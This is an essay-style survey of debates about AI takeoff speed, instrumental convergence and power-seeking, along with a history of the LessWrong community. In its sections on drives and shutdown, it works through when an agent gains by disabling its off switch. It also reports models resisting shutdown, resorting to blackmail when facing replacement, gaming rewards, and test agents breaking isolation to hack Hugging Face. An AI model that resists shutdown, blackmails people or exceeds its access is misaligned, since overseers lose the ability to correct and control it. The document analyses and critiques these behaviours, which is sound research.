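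Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021 and had trouble finding a near-term event on which their forecasts differed. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. On this evidence alone, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. However, the result reflects the pace of progress in one field and doesn't show whether a single project would get far ahead of the others.

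### Is the loop speeding up?

In 2008 Hanson guessed that engineers would first reach machine intelligence by copying human brains into computers, while Yudkowsky expected them to write its code by hand. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, which only large organisations could afford to do. Neither man foresaw this method, but its expense fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

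By 2026 researchers could measure some of the things the two men had argued about. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time had also been shrinking. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

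In the equation, shrinking doubling times are a sign that *a* is above 1, so these figures favour Yudkowsky. They also seem fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case. But *k* may not be constant, because companies have put far more money, chips and people into AI each year. Growth speeds up when *k* rises, even if *a* is 1 or less.

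METR tried to separate these explanations by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

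Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude models rate how far AI had automated them. A model could easily overrate its own contribution, but if Anthropic measured both months the same way, that bias would not explain so large a rise.

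If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This is the sort of bottleneck Hanson's view implies. But Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, so the rest probably took less time too. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

These findings are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected. They don't yet show that *a* is above 1, because one doubling of the pace need not lead to another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged the current speed-up to be five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They expected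 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was less sure, concluding "Still could go either way." He split the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thought the evidence for the step from better AI to more labour had become much stronger. The step from labour to total effort was less certain, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. A twofold speed-up without a matching jump in computing power ruled out the strongest versions of this objection, but a shortage of it could still slow progress later.

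AI also remains weaker at some of the work that research requires. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, people will have to keep choosing what to work on, which will limit the loop and favour Hanson's position for as long as the gap lasts.

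### Is anyone pulling away?

The gaps between developers favour Hanson more clearly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier at the end of 2026.

Developers with much less money were not far behind. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, so that anyone can run them. The best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so no company had kept its advantage to itself for long.

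The true gap may be larger, because companies keep their strongest models private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to see once its unreleased models are included. Know-how may also leak less in the future. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have no reason to do this if its rivals already knew everything useful or could not use what they learned.

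A close race in 2026 also doesn't rule out a runaway winner later. In the equation with *a* at 1.5, a follower three months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's capability after two years, but only a twelfth after 3.9 years. A three-month lag might therefore leave the follower unable to compete if *a* is 1.5, though it would matter little if *a* is 1. A lead that kept growing in capability, and not just in months, while the leader's own research sped up would support Yudkowsky's view. Public evidence did not show this by the end of 2026.

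Christiano's test was also unresolved, because world output had not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the economy then doubles within a year, there will have been no time for the slower doubling he expected first. If factories and power stations take years to catch up with the software, both doublings could still happen in the order he predicted. Christiano no longer expected much time to prepare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

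## Would a machine want to survive? The argument about drives

A machine able to take over the world would also need a goal that doing so would serve. Members of the Extropians and SL4 lists rejected early on the usual film version, in which the computer fears death, resents its makers or wants to rule. They argued instead that a machine without fear or ambition could still try to survive and gain power, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. This argument later became one of the main reasons people gave for expecting a superintelligence to be dangerous.

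### Punching a computer on the nose

Yudkowsky attacked the film version at length in *Creating Friendly AI*. He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI on the nose. A person would hit back, or would have to restrain himself, because an instinct for retaliation helped his ancestors survive. An AI without that instinct might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. In another example, someone who hates technology pulls a gigabyte of memory out of the computer that runs a city's traffic. The computer could work out that it had too little memory to model the traffic properly, but it would have no reason to take the theft personally.

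Yudkowsky argued that instincts, including selfishness, are complicated mechanisms that don't appear in software by accident. Natural selection built human emotions around the person who has them, because individuals are what survive and reproduce, but a programmer doesn't have to put a machine at the centre of its own goals. Yudkowsky called the idea of a resentful, rebellious AI "outright silly". He guaranteed that even an AI that tried to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about humans having had their time.

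### Survival as a means

Later in the same work, Yudkowsky described subgoals that he called "convergent" because they would appear under many different final goals without anyone designing them. A machine whose goal is to end traffic jams and one whose goal is to prove theorems will both do better if a capable machine with the same goal still exists tomorrow, and the simplest way to arrange that is to survive.

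This differs from a fear of death, and the machine would behave differently as a result. Yudkowsky pointed out that an equally capable machine with the same goals, newly arrived from the star Aldebaran, would serve those goals just as well. A machine that reasoned this way would let someone delete it if a good copy were running elsewhere, but it would object if an engineer left it running and rewrote its goals.

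Yudkowsky also explained that a machine has no subgoal of survival once it has achieved its goal for good, or if its goal is to end its own operation. He argued that a subgoal could not override the goal it served, so a Friendly AI would not harm people to stay in operation. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI".

He was much gloomier about an AI that was not Friendly. Turning all the matter in the solar system, human bodies included, into computers or machinery is also a convergent subgoal for any goal that more computing power would help. Even a tiny gain would be enough if the machine's goals gave no weight to leaving things as they are. On a smaller scale, he imagined a traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It does so because it has no concept that running over pedestrians is bad, not because it is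 fanatical about traffic.

His list also included cooperation. As long as people have something useful to a machine or can damage it, the machine has a reason to cooperate with them, even if its final goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. This makes the theory hard to test, because a weak machine might behave equally well whether its goals were good or terrible. Good behaviour by today's systems is therefore poor evidence of what stronger ones would do.

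### Paperclips

The standard illustration of this argument is a machine that makes paperclips. The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He doubted that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have any of the qualities his correspondent hoped for, beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain how an AI might acquire this goal.

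Bostrom told the story more fully at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and creates a machine whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips. The machine turns first the Earth and later more and more of space into paperclip factories.

It isn't clear who thought of the paperclip example first. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and the two men read each other's work. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the example. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his. Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives have found no mention of the example before March 2003.

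Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the paperclip example means. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people try to give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. Programmers might avoid the first failure by choosing the goal more carefully, but that would not help with the second, because the machine would not end up with the goal they chose. The 2003 message is too brief to confirm that Yudkowsky already had the second failure in mind.

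Bostrom added that such a machine would resist attempts to change its goal, and explained why with an analogy to friendship. A man who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a real friend wants to go on caring about you. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips can foresee that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. The same reasoning gave Bostrom some hope, since a machine that started out friendly would try to stay friendly.

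He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing desires and may not have a top goal at all. Bostrom thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence with one, so that its friendliness would last. Yudkowsky had already seen the drawback in 2001, when he listed preserving current goals among the convergent subgoals that a Friendly AI should avoid. He reasoned that a machine that protected its goals would also protect its programmers' mistakes.

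### Drives, orthogonality and convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought these subgoals together in a conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, behave more rationally, preserve their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He expected that, unless it was carefully designed, even this robot would resist being turned off, since it could then play no chess, and would try to break into other computers and copy itself. The word "drives" is misleading because it suggests urges such as hunger or lust, while Omohundro was describing conclusions the robot would reach by reasoning about how to achieve its goal.

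Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, split the case into two claims, which readers have used ever since. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

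Orthogonality is the older idea. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces it to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions. On this view, intelligence can help a machine achieve its goals, but no amount of intelligence will show it that computing the digits of pi is a foolish goal. Goertzel was objecting to this claim when he complained about the Mickey Mouse machine.

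The case for danger needs both theses. If orthogonality were false, greater intelligence might bring better goals, and a superintelligence might use its power for good. Without convergence, a machine whose goal was to count sand might do so without harming anyone. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) combined the two theses in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, arguing that a superintelligence with almost any final goal, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, would want the resources that people depend on. It would also recognise that people object to this, and would treat them as a threat. Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought people might then be no better placed to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans.

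Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis without accepting the argument's conclusion. The economist Caplan (2016) replied to a list of such claims from Yudkowsky. He readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements of orthogonality so full of jargon that he could not tell whether he agreed with them. He conceded little by agreeing, because orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Even if a sand-counting superintelligence could exist, that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build one.

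### When does preventing shutdown pay?

A small calculation shows when the argument works and when it fails. Suppose a machine assigns a value of 100 to finishing a task and 0 to not finishing it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will shut it down first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70. If disabling the switch prevents the shutdown but subtracts 5, the machine gets 100 − 5 = 95, so it disables the switch. It would leave the switch alone if disabling it subtracted more than 30.

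The machine's own survival has no value anywhere in this calculation. In general, if the task is worth *V*, the chance of shutdown is *p* and prevention costs *c*, then prevention pays whenever

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Here the comparison is 30 against 5. The result would be the same whether the task was making paperclips or curing malaria, but it depends on the numbers and on what the goal includes.

| Assumption | Leaves the switch alone | Prevents shutdown | Better choice |
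|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 95 | Prevent |
| Obeying a shutdown order counts as full success | 100 | 95 | Leave alone |
| The task takes a tenth as long | 96.5 | 95 | Leave alone |
| Prevention costs 35 | 70 | 65 | Leave alone |
| Attempts at prevention work only half the time | 70 | 45 | Leave alone |

One possible solution, shown in the second row, is to give the machine a goal that includes accepting shutdown, but it is hard to decide how much obedience should be worth. If obedience is worth 110, the machine would prefer a shutdown order to finishing the task, and might misbehave to receive one. If obedience is worth 90, leaving the switch alone yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97, which is more than the 95 from disabling it. But a machine that lost only 1 by disabling the switch would get 99, and so would disable it. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute examined problems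 of this kind in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and did not find a fully satisfactory solution.

In the third row, the risk of shutdown is spread evenly over the task, so a task that takes a tenth as long has only a 3.5 per cent chance of being interrupted. That risk is too small to be worth giving up 5 to remove. Once the task is finished, the machine has no reason to prevent shutdown, as Yudkowsky noted in 2001.

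The last row assumes that people will certainly shut the machine down if they catch it trying to stop them. With these numbers, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. A machine that became steadily better at such attempts would therefore behave perfectly until its chance of success passed 75 per cent, and then suddenly start trying to stop people from shutting it down, even though its goal had stayed the same. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on how weaker systems have behaved.

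### What Turner and colleagues proved

Whether most goals resemble the first row of the table or the other rows is partly a mathematical question. The best-known attempt to answer it is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out their argument in detail and then criticises it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is also the source of several objections below.

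Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V** is the total reward the agent can get from *s* if it acts perfectly, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and subtracting it leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

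They then compared actions that lead to different regions of the environment. If one region contains a copy of all the options in another, plus others, then entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" is measured by shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up. It can shut down, or it can stay on and reach any one of three other final states. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. Shutdown is only one of the four, so it has the largest reward in six of those ways, and the agent will avoid it in the other 18, or three-quarters of cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, mentions Atari games, where avoiding a virtual death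 helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to explore it.

The proof is sound, but it falls well short of showing how real machines will behave. It covers optimal policies, which are perfect plans for a given reward, and nobody can train a system to plan perfectly in a world as complicated as this one. The reward used in training also shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal, and engineers choose rewards deliberately rather than by random shuffling. In 2024 Turner himself criticised people for citing the theorem as evidence about how trained systems will behave.

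Thorstad shows that the result depends on how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the illustration above, replacing shutdown with 97 such states would send the agent there in 97 per cent of cases. Someone could object that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

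Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The prediction that a superintelligence would disempower humanity depends much more on this conjecture than on the theorem. The theorem is most useful as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about a machine's goals, since anyone who knows how engineers trained the machine has more evidence about them.

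### Instincts, agents and bank robbers

Many well-known critics have argued that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who fear an AI takeover project alpha-male psychology onto the idea of intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence and the survival instinct are separate, and that AI has not gone through the natural selection that gave animals this instinct.

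Yudkowsky had said almost exactly this in 2001. It is a good answer to the films, but it doesn't address the calculation about the switch, which involves no instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up that reply with the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

LeCun answered Russell in an online debate that year. He argued that the robot's reason for protecting itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The first point is the short horizon in the table, and it is correct for a robot that fetches one cup. The second depends on designers being able to reliably put safeguards into a machine's goals, which Hibbard and Yudkowsky had debated on SL4. Training is also a kind of selection. If a system earns rewards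 only when it finishes its tasks, training may strengthen whatever habits help it get past interruptions, whether or not it reasons about them.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned whether advanced AI would pursue goals in the sense the argument requires. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she distinguished an agent that consistently maximises one thing from systems that only behave as if they had goals in some situations. People are closer to the second kind. She thought there would be economic demand for systems that carry out tasks, but that they could be useful without having a single goal for the whole future.

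Companies now sell AI agents that pursue a task for hours and try another approach when the first one fails. These agents are goal-directed enough for the calculation about the switch to apply to them during a task. But they are not clearly maximisers with one lasting goal, and Grace's doubt about that kind of agent still stands. The distinction matters because a machine with the goal of finishing one day's work has far less reason to take over the world than one with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible forever.

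Thorstad objects that Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent achieve its goals to what agents are likely to do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting disaster has to show that machines would seek power, and that they would seek so much of it, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

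This is probably the best objection, because it shows what the argument is missing. Those who expect disaster usually reply that a badly trained machine would lack Thorstad's scruples. They point to systems that found unwelcome ways to earn their rewards. One agent, which lost points for every dry tomato it could see, put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Another learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple and that modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, as a machine does in one of Russell's examples. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

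The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act under pressure, because a machine can understand what people want without sharing their goals.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would be somewhat more likely to preserve its desires and to keep more choices open for later. However, Thorstad reports that Gallow doubted that disempowering people would keep the agent's options open, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

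*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the incentive to avoid human interference can be derived without picking goals at random, because any agent that has to keep operating to reach its goal loses something when people can stop it. But the paper concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Likewise, in the inequality above, *p* × *V* is greater than zero as long as the task is worth anything and shutdown is possible. Whether it is greater than *c*, once *c* includes the machine's concern for people and its chance of being caught, depends on the particular machine.

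### Shutdown, replacement and a break-in

By 2025 researchers could investigate such questions in actual systems. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes convergence as a conditional thesis, and argues that the philosophers' criticisms "do not dissolve the safety concern" but change what the evidence has to establish. Showing that resisting shutdown would be useful to a machine is no longer enough. Researchers also have to show that real systems resist shutdown because it is useful to them.

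Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Newspapers described this as a survival instinct.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a more mundane explanation. The models had instructions to complete their work and also to permit shutdown, and these may not have made clear which took priority. When the researchers stated plainly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade then tried its own clearer instructions, which greatly reduced resistance in some models, but others continued to resist.

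Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Even the remaining cases do not show that the models valued survival, because a model trained to put finishing its tasks above almost everything else would act similarly. That explanation fits less well with Palisade's finding that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, since a permanent shutdown stops the task no more than a temporary one does. The models may instead have been imitating how people or AI behave in their training text, a possibility researchers have begun to study separately.

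In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when their fictional employer's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Some did so when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. Many recognised in their reasoning that these actions were wrong but took them anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's moral understanding.

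Anthropic had designed these situations so that the models had few good alternatives, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The results show that models can reason from a goal to a harmful means of protecting it, but give little idea of how often this would happen in ordinary work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the wider debate. It finds that the argument from convergence needs substantial extra assumptions, and that much more experimental evidence would be needed to conclude that advanced systems will resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree.

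The most serious incident so far happened outside any experiment on survival. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored, and less by stealing the answers. METR did not identify self-preservation as their main aim.

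These agents resemble Omohundro's chess robot, not the machine in the films. They had a narrow goal, and they broke into computers because what they found there might help them achieve it. Yudkowsky had made a similar guess in 2001 about AIs that programmers breed by selecting the best problem-solvers. He thought that if these AIs lost their original goals along the way, the result would probably be an AI whose highest goal was "solving the problem placed before it", rather than a selfish one.

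The incident supports the claim that agents will seek access and information that people have not given them. It is only weak evidence that they will try to avoid shutdown, since an agent whose goal is a good score gains little by running after it has one. But in the table, disabling the switch was pointless because the task was short, and that protection weakens as companies give agents longer and longer jobs.

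## LessWrong as a community of argument, 2009–2023

After 2009, much of the debate among enthusiasts about takeoff and machine drives took place on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded that year. It became the main forum of the rationalist community, which formed around Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Members wanted to reason better about any subject that mattered to them. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, Yudkowsky also hoped that people who reasoned better would think better about AI. The site's habits and rules improved many arguments, but some also made it harder to challenge what members already believed.

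### Yudkowsky's essays and a private vocabulary

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, about 700 blog posts on how to reason. The moderators compare knowing them to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that 60 per cent of the material was standard, that a diligent reader could find another 25 per cent elsewhere, and that 15 per cent was original. His very long Harry Potter story, about a scientifically minded Harry, brought the site many of its readers.

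The Sequences gave members a shorthand. To "make beliefs pay rent" is to ask what a belief implies about future observations, and to drop it if it implies nothing. "Conservation of expected evidence" means that if one result of a test would make someone more confident, the opposite result has to make them less confident. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

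Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI has dangerous goals. She expects an AI with such goals to misbehave in a test 20 per cent of the time, and one without them 5 per cent of the time. If the AI misbehaves, her estimate should rise to 80 per cent. If it behaves well, her estimate should fall only to about 46 per cent. She can reasonably call good behaviour weak evidence of safety, but she can't count misbehaviour as evidence of danger and also count good behaviour as evidence that the AI is dangerous and hiding it.

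A member could make this point in four words that other members would understand but outsiders often would not. The site could have benefited from critics like Caplan, the economist who found Yudkowsky's statements of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

### Votes and gatekeepers

The early site ran on Reddit's code, and Maxwell said in *User:John Maxwell IV/FAQ* that members could vote just as they did on Reddit. The developers later rebuilt the site, and by the time of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) members could choose between a weak vote and a strong one. A vote's weight depends on the voter's "karma", the total score of everything they have written. jimrandomh, one of the developers, lists the values, and a selection follows.

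| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If twelve newcomers upvote a LessWrong comment and two members with 10,000 karma each strongly downvote it, each downvote counts for 9 points and the score is 12 − 18 = −6. The comment looks unpopular even though 12 of the 14 voters liked it. A reader of the EA Forum, an effective altruist site with the same vote weights, objected in *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* that "forum insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders". The real ratio there was smaller, because nobody had the 25,000 karma needed for a vote worth more than 9.

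One of LessWrong's developers defended the system by arguing that elsewhere on the internet, whoever turns up when a subject becomes popular dominates the voting. That is a fair point about difficult technical posts, which a crowd of new arrivals might bury. But members earn karma from other members' votes, so those who write what the community already likes gain more say over what it sees next. In 2022 the developers added a separate agreement vote for comments, which helps if people use it as intended. The two veterans in the example could use it to record their disagreement and leave the comment's score at 12.

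Moderators also read each new member's first post or comment before it appears. One moderator wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that a first post is "something like an admissions-essay". Newcomers may question common views on the site, but the moderators want them to respond to existing arguments. They set a particularly high standard for posts about AI. They put rejected submissions on a public page, without the author's name, so anyone can check their decisions.

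Expecting newcomers to read hundreds of essays first spares members from answering the same beginner's question every week, which Yudkowsky had also wanted to avoid on SL4. However, an expert with one good objection may not want to read that much, and the people who judge whether the site has already answered her objection mostly agree with its answer. Established authors also have some control over comments, and one of the moderation styles they can choose is called "Reign of Terror". According to LessWrong's FAQ, members with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban people from commenting there.

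### Who answered the surveys

The 558 people who responded to the site's 2023 survey had a median age of 29. Of these, 89 per cent were male at birth, 79 per cent were white and half lived in the United States. More than half worked or studied in computing. Two-thirds were atheists with no spiritual beliefs, and 64 per cent leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. About 38 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

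These figures are only a rough guide to the site's readers. LessWrong gets close to 1.7 million visits a month, so the 558 respondents are a small fraction of its readers even if each reader visits many times. The number of responses also varies, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020. People could skip questions, which makes some results less reliable than others. The average reported IQ was 135, for example, but only a quarter of respondents gave a score, and people with high scores are probably more likely to report them.

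Still, a group with such similar backgrounds may share blind spots. Young programmers are perhaps less able to find a flaw in an account of how governments behave than in an algorithm. When asked for the worst thing about LessWrong, several respondents called it an echo chamber. "AI content" was a common answer both to that question and to the one about the best thing.

### Karnofsky's proposal for a tool

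The most important early challenge came in May 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he explained to LessWrong's members why he would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute.

Karnofsky thought that a machine built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because a single mistake in the goal or the theory behind it could be fatal. He saw a safer design in Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person can, but only shows the driver the best route and lets them decide whether to take it. He called such a program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plan an agent. A very intelligent tool could work out which action would best achieve an aim, then describe the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky complained that the institute had neglected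 this possibility. He also thought its forecast of disaster required too many separate assumptions to be true at once.

He was just as critical of the institute as an organisation. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements and thought its staff had too much faith in their own rationality. But he did not claim to have proved its work worthless, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

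Yudkowsky answered in June, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that hardly any AI researchers had proposed this solution, so it was unfair to blame the institute for not discussing it. He also argued that Google Maps is safe for reasons that would not apply to a superintelligent planner. Everyone knows what makes a good route, and a driver can understand any route on the screen. A plan to end a disease using unfamiliar technology might have thousands of effects, and the program would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which was a large part of the original problem.

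This reply is strong for plans that nobody can follow, but weaker for tasks where people can check the result, such as factoring a 600-digit number. A tool limited to those tasks could still be very useful.

Other critics doubted that tools would stay tools. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more useful than tools and would learn better, because they could choose their own experiments. If a program takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, a tool takes eleven times as long as an agent. Events so far fit this prediction well. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it mainly answered questions, much like Karnofsky's tool, but companies went on to sell agents that work for hours without human approval.

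Members made Karnofsky's post one of the highest-rated in the site's history. All votes still counted equally, so veterans could not have lifted it there alone. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, accepted much of the criticism of its past management and agreed that it had not set out its arguments clearly enough. This is good evidence that the community could reward an attack on its founder's organisation. It is weaker evidence of how members would have treated an unknown critic, because Karnofsky was already well known to many of them and wrote in the long, careful style they admired. He later directed large grants towards work on the dangers of AI.

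### Roko's basilisk

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had handled an unwelcome post very differently. In July 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence built to benefit humanity might punish people who had known it was possible but had not done enough to bring it about. The threat would make people work harder, and the sooner the superintelligence arrived, the more lives it would save. By this reasoning, people who read the post were in more danger than those who had never heard the idea. Yudkowsky furiously rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills people who look at it.

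Roko's argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who did not help to build it is weak. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot make it arrive sooner, so it would have nothing to gain. Roko relied on speculative theories of decision-making, popular on the site, in which a machine might carry out a threat because people in the past had predicted that it would. Even if those theories are right, the machine has no reason to threaten someone who never gives in to threats. One can also just as easily imagine a superintelligence that punishes people who *did* help.

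Few members seem to have believed Roko's argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had not believed it either, and that he was angry because Roko had published something Roko himself thought could hurt readers. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the idea made it famous and kept anyone from posting a refutation on the site where worried readers were most likely to look for one. The moderators still reserve the right to remove content in exceptionally severe cases.

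### The comparison with religion

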